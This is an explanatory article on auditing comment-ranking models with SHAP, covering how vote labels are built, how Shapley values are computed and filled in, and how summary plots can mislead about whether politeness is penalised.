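# Using SHAP to audit what a ranking model rewards and penalises, and when prosocial language lowers the score

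## What does a model that ranks by predicted approval learn?

A learned ranking model gives each item in a collection a score and sorts the items by it. Nobody writes the scoring rule by hand: a program fits it to records of how people received earlier items. Where the records are votes or likes, the score is a forecast of approval, and a forum can use it to decide which comments readers see first. (Developers of chatbots fit something similar, called a reward model, to people's preferences between machine-written answers.)

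The fitted rule can run to thousands of small steps, so even the people who built the model can't tell by reading it which traits raise a text's score. SHAP, a method from cooperative game theory, divides a score among the model's input features, and auditors use it to infer which traits raise or lower a comment's rank. Some auditors report that politeness, agreement and support lower a comment's rank in certain communities. The reliability of such a report depends a good deal on where the model's labels came from and how politeness was measured.

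### From a comment to a place in the list

An invented comment answers a question about a car loan with "Thanks, I agree. Why not refinance it first?" The ranker works on features, which are numbers computed from the comment or its circumstances. One of the eight words is a first-person singular pronoun, so the feature for those pronouns is 12.5%. One of the two sentences ends in a question mark, so another feature is 0.5. Other features record the mood of the wording, its readability, who posted the comment and when. The model combines all these numbers into a single score, say 0.61, which ranks the comment below a rival at 0.70 and above one at 0.55. Politer wording might raise the score to 0.66 without changing the comment's rank.

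Studies of Reddit, a site made up of topical forums called subreddits, use much the same features. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) computed more than 100 features for each post. Many came from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), which uses a dictionary to measure the percentage of a text's words in categories such as positive emotion or certainty. They also included a sentiment score from −1 to 1, the Flesch reading-ease score (which rises as words and sentences get shorter), the share of sentences that are questions, and a toxicity score from 0 to 1, produced by Detoxify, a classifier of abusive language.

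Unlike those features, sentence embeddings don't have readable names. A neural network turns each text into a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, but no single number stands for anything in particular. Goyal and colleagues reduced 384 of these numbers to ten directions, which kept about 56% of the variation. They then read the thirty posts at each end of each direction to work out what it captured. One direction seemed to run from narrow requests for help to broad prompts for discussion.

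Metadata is everything about a comment except its wording, including the age of the author's account, the scores of the author's earlier posts, how often moderators removed those posts, the hour of posting, and the comment's position in the thread. Some rankers use metadata and others use only text, and this difference matters once votes are involved.

### Votes as labels

Before fitting a model, researchers have to turn votes into labels. They usually compare scores within a community, because a dull comment in a busy forum can collect more votes than a good one in a quiet forum. *VASTU*, a benchmark of Reddit comments (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), labelled a comment "high" if its score beat 95% of the comments in its subreddit and "low" if it fell below the 70th percentile, and dropped the rest. *The Language of Approval* compared the top quarter of a subreddit's posts with the bottom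 half, and also left out the posts in between.

The gap makes the labels cleaner, but the model is never trained on borderline comments. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) report that most Reddit comments never receive a vote, based on data gathered in 2013 and 2014. If that still holds, the low class probably mixes a few comments that readers disliked with many more that hardly anyone saw.

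Another approach is to learn from pairs of replies. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains a ranker, DialogRPT, on pairs of replies to the same comment, posted no more than an hour apart, where one received clearly more feedback than the other. The model gives the reply with more feedback a score a and the other a score b. Training increases e^a / (e^a + e^b), which serves as the probability that the first reply is the better received. If a is one point higher than b, this probability is 0.73. The formula depends only on the difference between a and b, so a score of 2 is meaningful only when compared with another reply's score.

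The one-hour limit is there because early replies attract more votes, whatever their quality. Earlier votes also influence later ones, and Glenski and Weninger measured this effect in an experiment on the live site. Every two minutes, their program picked a new comment and, at random, voted it up, voted it down or left it alone. Four days later, they recorded the final score, minus their own vote. A single down-vote cut comments' scores by 37% on average. A single up-vote had no clear effect on the average comment, though in a parallel experiment it raised the scores of posts by 11%. Because the program assigned votes at random, differences in quality can't explain these effects.

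They attribute this to visibility, because Reddit showed only the top 200 comments of a thread by default and one early down-vote may be enough to push a comment out of sight. An earlier experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, on a smaller site that listed comments by time, had found the opposite pattern, in which an up-vote raised a comment's final score and a down-vote had little effect. So the size and even the direction of the distortion seem to depend on how a site displays comments, and figures from 2013 may not apply to Reddit today.

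A ranker fitted to such votes learns their distortions as well as readers' taste. If jokes tend to be posted early in a thread, and early comments get extra votes, a model with the time of posting among its features can attribute those votes to timing. A model given only text can only attribute them to the traits of jokes, so it will score jokes higher than readers' liking for them would justify. The *VASTU* classifiers later explained with SHAP had only text features, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge in that paper that visibility, timing and bandwagon effects may influence the labels.

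### Boosted trees and AUROC

Those classifiers used boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a short flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the features, with a number at the end of each branch. In an invented example, the first question is whether a comment's politeness score exceeds 0.5 and, if it does, the second is whether the comment has fewer than ten words. Short polite comments get −0.2, long polite ones +0.1 and all others 0. Boosting builds many such trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. A further formula turns the sum into a probability. In *VASTU*, Goyal and colleagues used XGBoost, a standard program for this, with trees at most four questions deep and each tree's contribution shrunk to a twentieth. An auditor can't look up a single coefficient for politeness in such a model, because the effect of politeness can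 depend on other features, as it depends on length in the example, and is spread across many trees.

The usual measure of how well such a model separates high items from low ones is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the model scores a random high item above a random low one. Suppose two high comments get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three low ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The high comment has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, whereas guessing would give 0.5.

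The AUROC depends on the labels as much as on the model. When Goyal and colleagues narrowed the "high" class in *VASTU* from the top 5% of comments to the top 1%, the AUROC of all four models they re-tested rose by 0.04 or 0.05, because the extremes are easier to tell apart. A high AUROC also doesn't show what the model relies on, since two rankers could both reach 0.83 while relying on quite different features.

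### How prosociality becomes a number

Prosociality here means language that benefits other people or the conversation. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) made a widely used attempt to measure it in *Conversations Gone Alright*. They took Reddit conversations from 2017, each consisting of a comment made directly under a post and all the replies beneath it, and measured how well each one turned out using eight categories of outcome: information sharing, gratitude, esteem enhancement, social support, social cohesion, fundraising, mentoring and the absence of antisocial behaviour. Most of the measures are counts over the replies, such as the number of links to reference sites or the length of the longest exchange between two people, but politeness and supportiveness are averages.

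One of the esteem measures is the total score that voters gave the replies. The full set therefore includes approval, so using it to explain votes would be partly circular.

Bao and colleagues tested how well each measure matched human judgement. Annotators read 2,388 pairs of conversations and picked the more prosocial one in each pair, and the team scored each measure's match with those picks from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The longest two-person exchange scored 0.62, while politeness scored 0.03 and supportiveness 0.05, neither significantly different from zero. These low scores are a problem for later audits, because the prosociality group in *VASTU*'s SHAP analysis consists of agreement, politeness and support. The test isn't decisive, since it used average politeness across a conversation and the audit looks at single comments. Bao and colleagues also thought that better classifiers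 might change the results.

Their politeness scorer starts from BERT, a neural language model, which they trained further on Reddit text and then fitted to human ratings from two sources. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, in *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (2013), had people rate requests made on Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In Wang and Jurgens's *It's going to be okay* (2018), three annotators rated each of 9,032 replies for support, agreement, politeness and offensiveness. The support scorer used only this second set. The scores correlate with the human ratings at 0.58 for support and 0.66 for politeness. Squaring those figures gives the share of the variation in the ratings that each scorer captures, which is about a third for support and 44% for politeness.

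The origin of the agreement score is less clear. *VASTU* credits it to Bao and colleagues, but they defined no such measure. The score could plausibly come from the agreement ratings that Wang and Jurgens collected, though this is a guess.

Scores like these can be wrong in several ways, most obviously when a comment is sarcastic. Bao and colleagues detect gratitude with a fixed list of words and phrases, so "thanks for nothing" counts as thanks. The BERT scorers process whole sentences, which should help, but they can be no better than the ratings they learned from, and people disagree about politeness. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 506 people rated the politeness of emails, and their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Older raters found the same emails more polite than the youngest did, and raters with degrees found them less polite than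 raters without degrees did. The Wikipedia and Stack Exchange raters mostly agreed about the very polite and very rude requests but much less about those in the middle, where an ordinary forum comment presumably falls.

Wang and Jurgens found that annotators rated replies as slightly less supportive when they explained something or offered a new perspective on the person's situation, even though the annotators rated these replies as polite. Wang and Jurgens suspect that unrequested information can seem condescending. A patient correction can therefore get a lower support score even when it helps the reader a lot. Support also correlated with agreement at 0.71 and with politeness at 0.51, so it is hard to tell which of these features a ranker has learned.

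### The question for an audit

An audit of such a ranker only needs to show which features raise or lower its score, and for which items. Here, saying that a ranker "penalises" politeness means strictly that its score for a comment falls when the politeness feature increases and all other inputs stay the same.

A low score for an agreeing comment does not prove that a model penalises agreement. Gao and colleagues gave DialogRPT five possible replies to the remark "I love NLP!" (natural language processing). "Me too!" scored lowest, but another reply that agreed and gave reasons, that the field is useful and powerful, scored higher. "Me too!" may well have scored low because it added nothing beyond agreement, though five replies are too few to settle this.

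Suppose an audit of a gaming forum's ranker finds a penalty on politeness. People often confuse three claims that each need their own evidence: that the model lowers a comment's score when its politeness number rises, that voters in the forum mark comments down for being polite, and that polite comments are worse.

An auditor can test a statement about the model by changing its inputs and observing the score, but a statement about voters requires separating the effect of the wording from everything else that earns votes. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues attempt this by comparing posts in the same subreddit by users with similar records, adjusting for the day and hour. They still have to assume that nothing unobserved drives both the wording and the votes, and they say that no test can confirm this. Even a sound result would describe only the people who vote, about a tenth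 of users by the rule of thumb that Glenski and Weninger cite.

Goyal and colleagues treat a Reddit score as a signal of approval and state that it does not guarantee accuracy or quality. Votes therefore cannot establish that polite comments are worse, however many there are. In surveys, Reddit's users and moderators commonly list prosocial behaviour among the things they want, so a community's votes can conflict with its stated values.

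*VASTU* is inconsistent about whether its SHAP patterns describe only the models or also the voters' norms. In one appendix, it interprets the patterns as a sign that the models "learn genuine community norms rather than spurious correlations", but its limitations section acknowledges that the same features may reflect surface regularities instead of the norms that communities hold. The more cautious reading is better supported because the labels are vote counts that still include the effects of timing and visibility.

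## How does SHAP divide one predicted score among features?

SHAP explains a single score by how it differs from an average. Suppose a ranker's mean score over a set of reference comments, called the background data, is 0.325, and one comment scores 0.2. SHAP splits the difference of −0.125 into positive or negative amounts, called SHAP values, one for each of the comment's features. When the calculation treats a feature as unknown, it fills in values from the background data.

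### Shapley's formula

SHAP's rule for splitting a score comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might share it. A game here is a list of payoffs, one for every possible group of players, or coalition. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a formula for each player's share, now called the Shapley value.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the Shapley value with a parliament of 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a bill needs a majority. If the parties join the "yes" side one at a time, the second to join always turns a defeat into a win. Each party is second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, even though C has only two seats.

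In a ranker's game the players are the comment's features. The payoff of a coalition S, written v(S), is the model's mean score when the features in S have the comment's own values and all other features have values from the background data. The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i. M is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. The right-hand bracket is the marginal contribution, the change in the mean score when feature i joins S. The left-hand bracket is a weight, equal to the share of joining orders in which the members of S come first and feature i comes next. There are |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! such orders out of M! in total, so the formula averages the feature's marginal contribution over all the orders. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when feature i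 joins first, 1/3 when it joins last, and 1/6 for each of the two coalitions that contain exactly one other feature.

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here, "at random" means that players join in a random order. If a separate coin toss instead decided whether each other feature had joined, all four coalitions in the three-feature case would get a weight of 1/4. The result would be the Banzhaf value, whose amounts need not add up to the gap between the score and the mean.

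### What the axioms mean for a ranker

Four axioms together uniquely determine Shapley's formula. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, calls them efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity.

- Efficiency: a comment's SHAP values add up to its score minus the mean background score, however many features there are.
- Symmetry: two features get the same value if they would change the mean score equally whichever coalition they joined. Suppose a ranker gives a bonus only to comments that are both polite and supportive, and the two traits are independent and equally common in the background data. A comment with both traits then gets the same SHAP value for each.
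- Null player: a feature that never changes the mean score, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two parts, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its values for the parts. A program can therefore explain a boosted ranker's trees one by one and add the results.

These conditions allow only one formula. Any list of payoffs is a sum of simple games, each of which has a fixed payoff (possibly negative) when every member of a certain group is present and zero otherwise. In each simple game, the null player axiom gives players outside the group zero, symmetry gives members equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. By additivity, each player's share in the original game is the sum of their shares in the simple games.

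Accounts differ on the number of axioms. Beechey and colleagues write that the null player axiom follows from the other three. This seems to be wrong given how they state efficiency, because splitting the gap equally among all features, used or unused, satisfies the other three axioms but still gives an unused feature a share. The entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics helps explain the confusion. It lists three axioms and attributes them to Shapley, but its version of efficiency is stronger. It requires the members of any group that includes every player who makes a difference to share the whole payoff, which leaves nothing for null players.

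The axioms concern all possible games, but one comment provides only one. Neyman showed that it is enough to impose the axioms on that game, the smaller games that result from leaving players out, and sums and differences of these.

The uniqueness proof, however, assumes that the payoff for every subset of features is already known. It doesn't specify how to compute a ranker's score when some features are missing, so two auditors who compute it differently can both satisfy the axioms and report different SHAP values.

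### From Shapley to Lundberg and Lee

Several groups applied the formula to statistical models before SHAP existed. One early version, Shapley regression values, handled missing features by training a separate model on every subset of the features, which means 1,024 models for ten features. Later versions kept the original model, filled in missing features from the training data, and sampled only some of the subsets to save time. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) proposed "expectation Shapley values", which use the model's expected output as the payoff, and argued that they unified several existing explanation methods.

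Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed this into SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). They observed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a constant plus one amount for each feature that is present. They proved that, once the auditor has fixed how to handle absent features, Shapley's formula is the only method of this form that has three properties. Local accuracy means that the constant and the amounts add up to the model's output, as with efficiency. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's value does not fall.

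Some popular attribution methods lacked consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. In model A, the risk is 80 for a person with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the mean risk is 20. Model B is the same except that a cough always adds 10. An older method follows the tree from the top and attributes each change in expected risk to the feature tested at that step. Model A tests fever first, so for a person with both symptoms the method gives 20 to fever and 40 to cough. Model B tests cough first, so the method gives 25 to cough and 40 to fever. Cough matters more in model B, but its share is 25 instead of 40. SHAP gives 30 to each symptom in model A, and 35 to cough and 30 to fever in model B.

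Lundberg and colleagues also showed model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. This is mild support at best, because the two symptoms play identical roles in model A and most people would presumably divide the points equally without considering Shapley's other conditions.

### A polite comment in a debate forum

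An invented ranker with three yes-or-no features is small enough to work through completely. Evidence is 1 if the comment cites evidence, polite is 1 if it is polite, and debate is 1 in a debate forum and 0 in an advice forum. The rule is

score = 0.2 + 0.3·evidence + 0.2·polite − 0.5·polite·debate

So politeness adds 0.2 to the score in an advice forum and subtracts 0.3 in a debate forum. In the background data, the features are independent and each is true half the time, so a quarter of the comments are polite and in debate forums. The mean score is therefore 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.1 − 0.125 = 0.325.

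A polite comment with evidence in a debate forum scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2. To find the SHAP value of "polite", we go through the six orders and record the mean score just before and just after "polite" joins.

| Order of joining | Mean before "polite" | Mean after "polite" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| polite, evidence, debate | 0.325 | 0.300 | −0.025 |
| polite, debate, evidence | 0.325 | 0.300 | −0.025 |
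| evidence, polite, debate | 0.475 | 0.450 | −0.025 |
| evidence, debate, polite | 0.350 | 0.200 | −0.150 |
| debate, polite, evidence | 0.200 | 0.050 | −0.150 |
| debate, evidence, polite | 0.350 | 0.200 | −0.150 |

In the first row, "polite" is added while the type of forum is still unknown. The forum is a debate forum half the time, so the mean score with politeness fixed at 1 is 0.2 + 0.15 + 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.3, a fall of 0.025. In the last row, the forum is already fixed as a debate forum, where politeness lowers the score by 0.3. But half the background comments are polite, so the mean already included half of that drop and the fall is 0.15. The average of the six changes is −0.0875.

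The same steps give −0.1875 for "debate" and +0.15 for "evidence". The three values add up to −0.125, which is the difference between the score of 0.2 and the mean of 0.325.

The same comment scores 0.7 in an advice forum. "Polite" still changes the score by −0.025 when it is added before "debate", but by +0.1 when it is added afterwards, so its SHAP value is the average, +0.0375. "Evidence" again gets +0.15. "Debate" gets +0.1875 even though its value is 0, because a polite comment scores higher outside a debate forum and SHAP credits the forum for that.

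These SHAP values don't measure the effect of editing the comment. If the author in the debate forum drops the politeness and changes nothing else, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Politeness was therefore lowering the score by 0.3, more than three times the size of its SHAP value. The edit raises the SHAP value of "polite" from −0.0875 to +0.0875 and that of "debate" from −0.1875 to −0.0625, and these two increases add up to 0.3.

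A different background can even reverse the sign. Suppose 90% of the background comments come from debate forums, and the ranker stays exactly as it was. For the polite comment in the advice forum, "polite" now brings −0.125 when it joins before "debate" and +0.1 when it joins afterwards. Its SHAP value is −0.0125. An auditor who took a negative value for a penalty would conclude that the ranker marks politeness down in this advice forum, where dropping the politeness would actually lower the score by 0.2. (Impossibility theorems show that such trouble isn't peculiar to small examples.)

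A more common version of the same mistake is to read a negative SHAP value for politeness as a sign that the ranker penalises politeness. Lundberg and Lee note that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the distance of its value from the mean. "Evidence" fits this, since 0.3 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.15. If a linear ranker has a positive coefficient for politeness, every comment that is less polite than average gets a negative SHAP value for politeness, even though more politeness always raises the score.

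SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues proposed, can separate the effect of politeness itself from the effect of its combination with the forum. They measure how much one feature's contribution changes when another is present, and give half of the joint effect to each. In the debate forum, the −0.0875 for "polite" consists of −0.025 for politeness itself and −0.0625 for the combination. In the advice forum, politeness itself still contributes −0.025, but the combination contributes +0.0625. The value for "polite" therefore differs between the forums only because of the interaction, which ordinary SHAP values do not show separately.

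### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

How SHAP fills in values for absent features matters a lot when features are correlated, as real text features often are. It didn't matter in the example because the features there were independent.

Suppose a ranker uses the rule score = 0.4 + 0.2·polite. A second feature, "thanks", records whether the comment contains a thank-you, but the model doesn't use it. Each feature is true for half the background comments, and the two have the same value in 90% of them. A comment with both traits scores 0.6 and the background mean is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.1 between the two features.

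Interventional filling draws values for the absent features independently of the known ones. When only "thanks" is known, the calculation still draws politeness at random from all comments, so the mean stays at 0.5. "Thanks" therefore gets zero and "polite" gets the full +0.1.

Conditional filling draws the absent values only from comments that share the known ones. Nine in ten comments with a thank-you are polite, so when "thanks" joins first, the mean rises by 0.08 to 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. When "thanks" joins second, after "polite", the mean doesn't change. The average contribution of "thanks" is therefore +0.04, which gives two fifths of the credit to a feature the model never uses. "Polite" adds 0.1 if it joins first and 0.02 if it joins second, an average of +0.06. All four axioms still hold, because "thanks" changes the mean score under conditional filling and so doesn't count as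 a null player.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling, but their practical methods often assumed independent features, which amounts to interventional filling. Other researchers then objected that conditional filling can give credit to irrelevant features and that interventional filling can feed the model impossible inputs. For example, if one feature is the percentage of first-person pronouns and another is the percentage of all pronouns, independent draws will sometimes make the first larger than the second. A tree model still returns a score for such an input, but we can't tell from its training whether that score is sensible.

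Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They call conditional filling "observational". They support their argument with three demonstrations.

The first example used health survey data on 25,535 people to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but deliberately not from body mass index. Interventional filling gave body mass index no credit, while conditional filling gave it some because it correlates with the features the model used.

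In Chen and colleagues' second case, a bank has rejected a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. The answer depends on the bank's particular model. The researchers trained a model to predict default on loans from a lending site and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. They then replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and tracked the predicted risk. It fell much further with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. But the test favours interventional filling, which works in almost the same way, resetting one feature while leaving correlated features alone. Real applicants may not be able to change their income without also changing other things.

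The third case uses measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depends on 40 of them. A sparse linear model tends to give weight to one gene in a correlated group and none to the rest, so it can miss the gene that affects the response. Conditional filling spread credit across the group and so recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional filling did. With a model that itself spreads coefficients across correlated genes, the interventional values also reflected the correlations better.

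The argument for interventional filling is persuasive for most audits of a ranker. A penalty describes how the model responds to its inputs, so a feature that the model doesn't use shouldn't get credit or blame. Conditional filling is more useful for detecting proxies. If a developer removes a sensitive feature, such as an author's native language, conditional values can show that the remaining features still carry some of the same information, though Chen and colleagues point out that simply checking the correlations can do this too.

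The name "interventional" can be misleading here, because the method changes only the model's input values and gives no causal evidence about the voters.

### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute the values

The formula can be applied directly to three features, which have only eight coalitions. Twenty features have over a million coalitions, and 100 features have around 10³⁰. Goyal and colleagues computed about 100 features for each Reddit post.

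Sampling is the simplest way around this. A program draws a random order of the features and a random background comment, then switches the features one at a time from the background comment's values to those of the comment being explained. It records how much the score changes when the feature of interest is switched, and averages that change over many repeats. In *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues apply SHAP to the weights in a ranking formula and note that sampling gives good approximations in reasonable time even when exact computation is intractable.

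KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually needs fewer runs of the model. It works with any model, because it only needs the scores, and it estimates all the SHAP values together:

1. Choose a set of coalitions. Each one is a list of which features are present.
2. For each coalition, keep the comment's own values for the present features, fill in the others from the background data, and compute the mean score.
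3. Fit a linear regression that predicts these means from the lists of present features. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

The regression gives a coalition of s of the M features the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, s) · s · (M − s)], where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, coalitions of one or three get 1/4 each and coalitions of two get 1/8, so the nearly empty and nearly full coalitions count most. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which in practice forces the regression to match the background mean and the actual score exactly. When the regression uses these weights and includes every coalition, its coefficients equal the SHAP values. An earlier method, LIME, used the same kind of regression but chose the weights by rule of thumb, so its results could violate local accuracy or consistency.

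The regression also shows that SHAP values leave out information about how features interact. In the debate forum example, it predicts a mean of 0.325 − 0.0875 = 0.2375 when only "polite" is present, but the true mean is 0.3. It predicts 0.1375 for "debate" alone, where the true mean is 0.2. No three numbers could match all eight means, because politeness and forum type interact. The SHAP values are the best fit under KernelSHAP's weights.

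TreeSHAP only works for decision trees, including the boosted trees in *VASTU*, but it is exact and fast. Lundberg and colleagues report that it can explain a prediction from 1,000 trees, each ten questions deep, with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. The direct method's computing time doubles with every extra feature, while TreeSHAP's worst-case time grows in proportion to T·L·D². Here T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of branch ends in a tree and D is the greatest depth. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) estimates that general-purpose methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to get precise values for a kidney disease dataset with 333 features.

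The two versions of TreeSHAP fill in absent features differently. The original version needs no background data. At a question about an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training items that went each way. In the invented tree, short polite comments get −0.2, long polite ones get +0.1 and all others get 0. If 60% of the polite comments in training were short, a polite comment of unknown length gets 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.1 = −0.08. Some authors call this version conditional because the 60% refers to polite comments only. But it only roughly approximates conditional filling, because a feature that appears in none of the trees always gets zero, whereas conditional filling gave "thanks" +0.04 above.

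The interventional version compares the comment with one background comment at a time and averages the results. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gives the proof that it works, which the original publication left out. The idea is to split a tree into its separate paths from top to bottom. Each path is an all-or-nothing game because it contributes its number only if a comment passes every test along it.

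In the same tree, a short polite comment gets −0.2 and a long impolite one gets 0. SHAP divides this difference between politeness and length one path at a time. On the path for short polite comments, the first comment passes both tests and the second fails both, so politeness and length get −0.1 each. The path for long polite comments contributes +0.1 only when politeness comes from the first comment and length from the second, so politeness gets +0.05 and length gets −0.05. The remaining path contributes 0. In total, politeness gets −0.05 and length gets −0.15, which add up to −0.2. A program can do this for any path with one small formula, without listing the coalitions.

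Laberge and Pequignot point out that the standard SHAP software uses the interventional version whenever the user supplies background data. Two audits of the same ranker with the same software can therefore produce different numbers for correlated features if only one auditor supplies background comments.

### Log-odds and probabilities

A boosted classifier adds up its trees' outputs to get the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts log-odds of z back into a probability. An auditor can use SHAP to explain either number. Both rank the comments in the same order, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability, but their SHAP values differ.

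One reason is that the probability scale is compressed near its ends. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises a probability of 0.95 only to 0.98. A feature that adds the same amount to every comment's log-odds therefore changes the probability a lot for some comments and hardly at all for others. The compression also makes features interact. Even if politeness and evidence each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, the effect of politeness on the probability depends on whether the comment cites evidence.

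Even the sign of a SHAP value can change between log-odds and probability. Suppose politeness is a ranker's only feature, and that half the background comments have log-odds of −6 and the other half +2, for a mean of −2. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.002 and 0.88, with a mean of 0.44. A comment with log-odds of −1 has a probability of 0.27. It is above the mean in log-odds but below it in probability, so the SHAP value of politeness is correctly +1 in log-odds and −0.17 in probability.

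An auditor can't simply convert SHAP values for log-odds into SHAP values for probability afterwards. *Explainable AI for Trees* states that no simple adjustment of the values accounts exactly for a curved transformation of the output, and it offers an approximation instead. For each background comment, the program finds the SHAP values of the difference in log-odds and rescales them to add up to the difference in probability. It then averages the results over the background. The paper's experiments used 200 background samples to keep the estimates stable.

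## How do single attributions become a claim about the whole model?

A SHAP value explains one score. To describe a whole ranker, an auditor computes SHAP values for thousands of comments and summarises them in an average or a plot. Different summaries can give quite different impressions of the same model.

This is easy to check with the invented ranker from the debate forum example, because we know its rule: score = 0.2 + 0.3·evidence + 0.2·polite − 0.5·polite·debate. In the background data, each feature is true for half the comments, independently of the others. Evidence doesn't interact with politeness or forum type, so only the four combinations of politeness and forum type matter here.

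| Comment | SHAP value of "polite" | SHAP value of "debate" | Effect of politeness on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| polite, debate forum | −0.0875 | −0.1875 | −0.3 |
| impolite, debate forum | +0.0875 | −0.0625 | −0.3 |
| polite, advice forum | +0.0375 | +0.1875 | +0.2 |
| impolite, advice forum | −0.0375 | +0.0625 | +0.2 |

### Bar charts of mean absolute SHAP

The most common summary is mean absolute SHAP, which averages the SHAP values after dropping their signs. Over the background data it is 0.15 for evidence, 0.125 for "debate" and 0.0625 for "polite". Auditors usually draw these numbers as a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. Each bar shows how far, on average, a feature moves scores away from the background mean in either direction.

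A long bar doesn't imply that the feature has a direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *φ-Table* with a model that depends on the square of a feature. Similarly, if a ranker marked comments down for being much shorter or much longer than usual, there would be no yes-or-no answer to whether it rewards length. Length would have a large mean absolute SHAP value, but if short and long comments were equally common, a straight line fitted to its effect would be flat.

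Rare features get short bars in a chart of mean absolute SHAP values, even when their effect is large. If a yes-or-no feature adds c to the score and is true for a share q of the background comments, its mean absolute SHAP value is 2cq(1 − q). With c = 0.3, the evidence feature gets 0.15 if it is true for half the comments, while a feature with the same effect that is true for only 2% of them gets 0.012. In a model of mortality, *Explainable AI for Trees* found that blood protein had low average importance, even though such features can be among the most important for a particular person.

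The bar for "polite" is also too short because part of the effect of politeness cancels before the auditor takes absolute values. Politeness has opposite effects in the two kinds of forum, and a SHAP value averages over different orders of adding the features, including those in which the forum is still unknown when politeness is added. Switching politeness on or off changes the score by 0.3 in debate forums and 0.2 in advice forums, an average of 0.25. Switching the forum changes the score by 0.5 for polite comments and not at all for impolite ones, which also averages 0.25, yet the bar for "debate" is twice as long.

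Sampling error can also lengthen a feature's bar in a chart of mean absolute SHAP values. If an auditor estimates SHAP values from a sample of coalitions, a feature whose true values are close to zero may get estimates on both sides of zero, and dropping the signs turns that scatter into a positive average. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that the absolute values of such estimates no longer follow a normal distribution, which complicates tests of whether one feature really outranks another. Exact methods such as TreeSHAP don't introduce this sampling error.

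### Plots of every item

Lundberg and colleagues proposed the SHAP summary plot to show what a bar chart leaves out. Each feature has a row, and each item is a dot in that row, placed by its SHAP value for the feature. The dot's colour shows the feature's value for that item, typically from blue for low to red for high. In the row for "polite", the red dots of polite comments would lie at −0.0875 and +0.0375, and the blue dots of impolite ones at +0.0875 and −0.0375. An auditor could see from the mixed colours that politeness raises some comments' scores in this ranker and lowers others, but not what the direction depends on.

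Turning single attributions into a claim about the whole model requires a dependence plot, which has the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical one. Items with the same feature value can have different SHAP values because of interactions, and colouring the dots by another feature may show whether that feature is responsible. As "polite" goes from 0 to 1, its SHAP value falls from +0.0875 to −0.0875 in debate forums and rises from −0.0375 to +0.0375 in advice forums. Both slopes have the right sign but understate the true effects of −0.3 and +0.2, because SHAP assigns part of each effect to "debate".

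The slopes can also have the wrong sign. Against the background with 90% debate comments, the line for advice forums would slope slightly downwards, even though politeness raises the score there. A dependence plot shows how a feature's attribution changes with its value, which is usually, but not always, a good guide to how the score changes.

Some auditors reduce the plot to a number. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) fits boosted trees to predict when an expression survives being written out by one language model and read back by another. It reports each feature's share of the total mean absolute SHAP and, separately, the correlation between the feature's values and its SHAP values. For "polite", this correlation is −1 among debate comments, +1 among advice comments and −0.37 over the whole background. The pooled figure again hides the opposite directions in the two forums.

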